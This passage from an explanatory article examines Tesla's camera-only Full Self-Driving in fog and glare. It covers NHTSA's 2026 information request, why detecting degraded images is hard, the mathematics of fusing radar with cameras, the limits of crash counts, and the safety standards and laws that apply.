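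In April 2025, Tesla also announced "direct photon counting", which it said eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. The name suggests that the network takes raw sensor values as input instead of a processed picture. If so, it would help when rounding the brightness values loses contrast. The coat and wall in the earlier example, seen from 100 m in the 100 m fog, differ by about five of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. A sensor that records 4,096 levels would separate them by about 80. But the sensor's noise would remain, and glare strong enough to saturate the sensor would still erase part of the picture.

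### The information request and its status

NHTSA sent Tesla 24 detailed requests on 2 July 2026, in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Several of them cover exactly what outsiders would need to know to judge the system:

- the greatest distances at which it can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare
- the time between the first sign of poor visibility, the system's recognition of it and the alert to the driver
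- the reasons for a 2024 change that turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime
- all material behind an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us".

NHTSA considers Tesla's "Radar Saves Us" document particularly relevant to the company's understanding of the limits of cameras alone. The document's contents are not public. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) infers from the title that it almost certainly contains evidence in favour of radar. Playtech's *Tesla, pusă sub presiune de propriul document „Radar Saves Us”* is more careful, noting that the title could be ironic or refer to one narrow technical case.

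Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 requests, including those on the radar document, the individual crashes and Tesla's own tests. By early December 2026, NHTSA had announced neither a recall nor the end of the investigation.

Much of the evidence may never become public. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla requested confidentiality for all of an earlier reply, so no public version exists. Hill and Parkinson (2026) raise the same problem with the redacted federal crash records in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*.

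Version 15 of the software began to reach customers in November 2026. The release notes in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) list a new vision encoder (the part of the network that processes camera images) and better speed handling in bad weather. Tesla reports a 25-fold improvement in "critical interventions" but gives no figure for fog, dust or glare. Findings about the cars that crashed may therefore not apply to the new version, but the release notes don't show that Tesla has fixed the problem.

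### Why noticing degradation is a separate ability

A degradation detector has to detect when an image is too poor to classify reliably. A network that classifies well can still be bad at this. Tesla appears to treat the two as separate tasks, since NHTSA requested the training data, decision thresholds and error counts for two components called Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker.

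A classifier's output is a poor way to detect its errors. A network that misses a car in fog produces no car detection, just as it would on an empty road. Confidence scores don't solve this, because a network can assign high confidence to a wrong category.

Making a classifier more robust can also make degraded input harder to detect. If batch normalisation re-estimates its statistics in fog, the activations in later layers may no longer show that fog was present. The change in the statistics is a useful warning, so the system has to report it separately. Blur-pooling similarly filters out some noise, so a warning system that reads only the filtered feature maps has less evidence of a noisy camera than one that reads the original image.

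Low contrast is also ambiguous, because a blank wall in clear air and a patterned wall in thick fog can produce almost the same pixel values. A degradation detector therefore needs other evidence, such as whether distant objects look paler than near ones or whether the horizon has disappeared. Aher's weak results on estimating camera health from driving clips suggest this may be hard to learn.

The warning also has to come early. The table uses the stopping-distance formula for dry asphalt from Vassilev and colleagues and assumes fog with a visibility of 100 m. A reaction time of one second suits an alert driver, while three seconds is an illustrative figure for someone who first has to look up and understand the situation.

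| Speed | Stopping distance, 1 s reaction | Contrast left at that distance | Stopping distance, 3 s reaction | Contrast left at that distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 mph (48 km/h) | 26 m | 46% | 53 m | 21% |
| 45 mph (72 km/h) | 48 m | 24% | 88 m | 7% |
| 65 mph (105 km/h) | 87 m | 7% | 146 m | 1% |

At 65 mph, a driver who needs three seconds to react must start reacting when a stationary car is 146 m away. At that distance, the coat and wall would differ by about one brightness level in an ordinary image file, and no classifier could reliably recognise the car. The system therefore has to respond to the fog by slowing down or handing control to the driver before an obstacle is visible. An alert that depends on the cameras losing track of a vehicle will usually come too late.

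A more sensitive detector gives earlier warnings but also more false alarms. Suppose visibility is poor for 1% of driving time, and a detector raises an alarm during 90% of that time and 5% of the rest. Only about 15% of its alarm time would be justified. Drivers learn to ignore such a detector, so a manufacturer has a reason to raise the threshold or soften the alert, but either change can make a real warning easier to miss. NHTSA asked Tesla what trade-offs it had observed when it reduced false detections of poor visibility and the unnecessary braking they caused.

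Driver assistance relies on the driver as a backup. According to NHTSA, the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had exceeded what FSD could handle, or that they were responsible for intervening. With version 15, Tesla's cabin camera can monitor more drivers who wear hats or sunglasses, but the monitoring is less strict in higher-speed driving modes.

Some Tesla vehicles no longer have a driver as backup. In September 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin with the Cybercab, which has no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals, as NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) describes. UA.News' *Tesla asked to classify its response to NHTSA on Cybercab safety* reports that Tesla's guide for emergency services includes moderate fog among the car's operating conditions. With nobody to warn, the car must slow down or stop on its own when its cameras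 can't see.

### Cameras alone or several sensors

Tesla argues for using cameras alone on the grounds that adding a second sensor can make perception worse. In messages to Electrek's editor, Elon Musk wrote that vision had become so good that radar "actually reduces signal/noise", and that cameras alone would be safer than cameras with ordinary radar. Radar does produce misleading echoes, and older automotive radars locate objects too coarsely to reliably distinguish a stopped car from a bridge or a roadside sign. If the radar detects an obstacle and the camera does not, the software has to choose which result to use. Relying on the radar too often causes needless braking, but ignoring it whenever the two disagree makes it useless.

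Statistics gives a precise condition for when a second sensor helps. Let a camera and a radar estimate the distance to the car ahead, with independent errors that average zero and have standard deviations σ_c and σ_r. The most accurate weighted average gives each sensor a weight in proportion to 1/σ², and its own error is

σ = 1/√(1/σ_c² + 1/σ_r²)

When a camera and a radar are weighted according to their current errors, their combined error is always smaller than either sensor's own. Suppose the camera's error is 1 m in clear air and the radar's is 2 m. The camera gets 80% of the weight, and the combined error is 0.9 m. If fog raises the camera's error to 10 m and the software keeps the old weights, the combined error is 8 m. If the software updates the weights, the radar gets 96% and the combined error falls to just under 2 m.

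Adding radar therefore doesn't remove the need to detect degradation. A system that wrongly estimates its camera's reliability can fail to benefit from a good second sensor, and errors about the radar's reliability can make it perform worse than with the camera alone. This supports Musk's argument against combining sensors badly, but not the removal of a sensor that fails in different conditions from the camera. Musk conceded to Electrek that vision with high-resolution radar would be better than vision alone, but said no such radar existed when Tesla made its choice. Electrek, which openly favours radar, replies that suitable radars have been widely available for years.

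Fog affects the sensors differently because of their wavelengths. Automotive radar uses waves about 4 mm long, hundreds of times the size of a typical fog droplet, so fog scatters very little of their energy. Lidar uses near-infrared light, which fog scatters about as much as visible light. A lidar pulse also crosses the fog twice, so the fraction that survives is exp(−2βd). At 50 m in the 100 m fog, this is 5%, compared with 22% for light that travels one way to a camera. Lidar can partly compensate by timing its echoes, which helps separate the reflection of a car from the earlier reflections of nearby fog.

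Radar can measure the distance and speed of a vehicle ahead when the camera image has lost contrast. NHTSA found that FSD had lost track of or failed to detect vehicles ahead in such conditions, so it is plausible that radar would have helped in some of these crashes, though none of the agency's public documents establishes this. Radar can't replace a camera classifier, because it can't read a speed limit sign or distinguish the colour of a traffic light.

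### What crash reports can and can't establish

In these crashes, a car enters glare or fog, the software keeps operating, the driver gets a late warning or none, and the car fails to respond to something ahead. Image benchmarks do not cover this sequence, in which a classification error is at most one step. A better classifier could interrupt it, but so could an earlier alert, a lower speed or another sensor.

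Tracing a crash to a network's architecture is much harder. The agency's public documents don't describe the layers of Tesla's networks or show whether the networks filter before downsampling. The nine crashes also involved different kinds of degradation, and a filter would not help where glare had saturated the sensor.

Replaying the video recorded in a crash could help show whether a network's design contributed to it. Tesla estimated from a post-incident analysis that its update might have affected three of nine crashes, and NHTSA has asked it to assess photon counting for each crash in a similar way. A manufacturer could run the same recordings through two networks trained identically, one with blur-pooling and one without. It would also need recordings of uneventful drives in poor visibility, because a change that corrects the errors in nine crashes might introduce errors on other drives.

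The crash count doesn't give a failure rate either, because that also depends on the distance driven with FSD in poor visibility. If 1% of a hypothetical billion FSD miles were in poor visibility, nine crashes would mean one per 1.1 million such miles. If the share were 0.1%, it would be one per 111,000. Comparing FSD's safety with a person's would also require the crash rate of human drivers in similar conditions.

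NHTSA has asked Tesla for its monthly mileage in each driving mode from July 2024 onward. This will help, but the request doesn't separate foggy miles from clear ones, and the period it covers starts after the fatal crash of November 2023. Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they’ve waited for* (2026) reports that the number of paying FSD customers rose from 1.04 million to 1.74 million in the year to the third quarter of 2026, so crashes could increase even if each mile became safer.

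The number of crashes is uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that it could not consistently identify all relevant crashes because of limits in its data and labelling, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. Reports can also arrive late. Tesla reported the fatal crash of November 2023 seven months later, and in *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) NHTSA said it had found numerous Tesla reports submitted several months or more after the crashes.

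### What safety standards and the law require

ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the design is inadequate for the situation, such as when a camera works as specified but can't see through fog. Engineers have to identify the conditions that could trigger dangerous behaviour, estimate the risk, and then improve the system or restrict where it operates. They test known dangerous situations and search for unknown ones. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops paying attention.

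ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies this kind of reasoning to AI in road vehicles. Under it, developers derive requirements for a network from the safety requirements of the whole vehicle, check that the training and test data cover the conditions in which it will operate, support their safety argument with evidence, and monitor the network after its release. Neither document sets a required accuracy in fog, and both are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

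Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout their lifetime. They must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those in their surroundings. The article lists backup systems as one way to achieve this. Under Article 13, the instructions for use must state the system's tested accuracy and robustness, along with any foreseeable circumstances that could reduce them. Fog would be such a circumstance for an outdoor camera.

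Article 15 does not apply directly to most cars. For AI in vehicles that need EU type approval, the Act instead obliges the European Commission to take these requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules. The article does apply to high-risk AI in some other regulated products, such as many medical devices. The Act as adopted applies it to these products from August 2027, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying this until August 2028 at the latest.

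According to Digital Trends, China's binding standard GB 44721-2026 sets performance requirements for how automated cars respond to hazards and calls for confirmatory tests by third parties. The standard takes effect in July 2027. It covers systems that can drive without constant supervision in defined conditions, so it excludes driver assistance such as the supervised version of FSD.

### Whether an ImageNet-C score counts as evidence

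An ImageNet-C score could be minor evidence in a safety argument under these standards. A developer might use it to choose between two candidate networks, or to show that noise is a weakness that needs further tests. The results for individual corruptions would be more useful than the mCE.

The score could not show that a vehicle is safe enough in fog, because its severity levels don't correspond to visibilities in metres and it doesn't measure how far away the network recognises an object or how soon the car reacts. Performing better than AlexNet is also not a safety requirement.

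A safety requirement would have to specify the whole task. It might state that in daylight fog with 100 m visibility, the car must either detect a stationary vehicle in time to stop or already be travelling slowly enough to stop within the distance it can see. Testing this requires the actual camera, recorded or carefully simulated fog, enough approaches to estimate a failure rate, and the software that decides when the picture is no longer good enough.
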